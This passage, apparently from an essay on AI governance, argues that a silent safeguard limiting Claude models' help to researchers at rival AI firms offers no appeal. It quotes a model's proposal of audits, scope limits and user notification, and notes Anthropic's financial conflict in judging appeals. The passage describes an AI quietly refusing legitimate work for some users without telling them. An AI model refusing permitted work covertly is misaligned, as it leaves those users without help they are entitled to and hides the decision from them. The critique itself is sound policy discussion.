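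**Appeal** depends on the other limits, since nobody can contest a decision they don't know about. Security professionals can apply for verified access to some Claude models, but Anthropic's description of the competitor safeguard offers AI researchers no equivalent. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes an answer from Fable 5 that suggests independent audits, firm limits on scope, and telling verified, legitimate users when an intervention affects them. The essay acknowledges that articles the model had found online probably influenced the answer, but the suggestion is sensible. An appeal would also need a reviewer who doesn't profit from the refusal. Anthropic can plausibly judge whether a penetration tester is honest, but it has a financial interest in refusing an applicant who is building a rival model.
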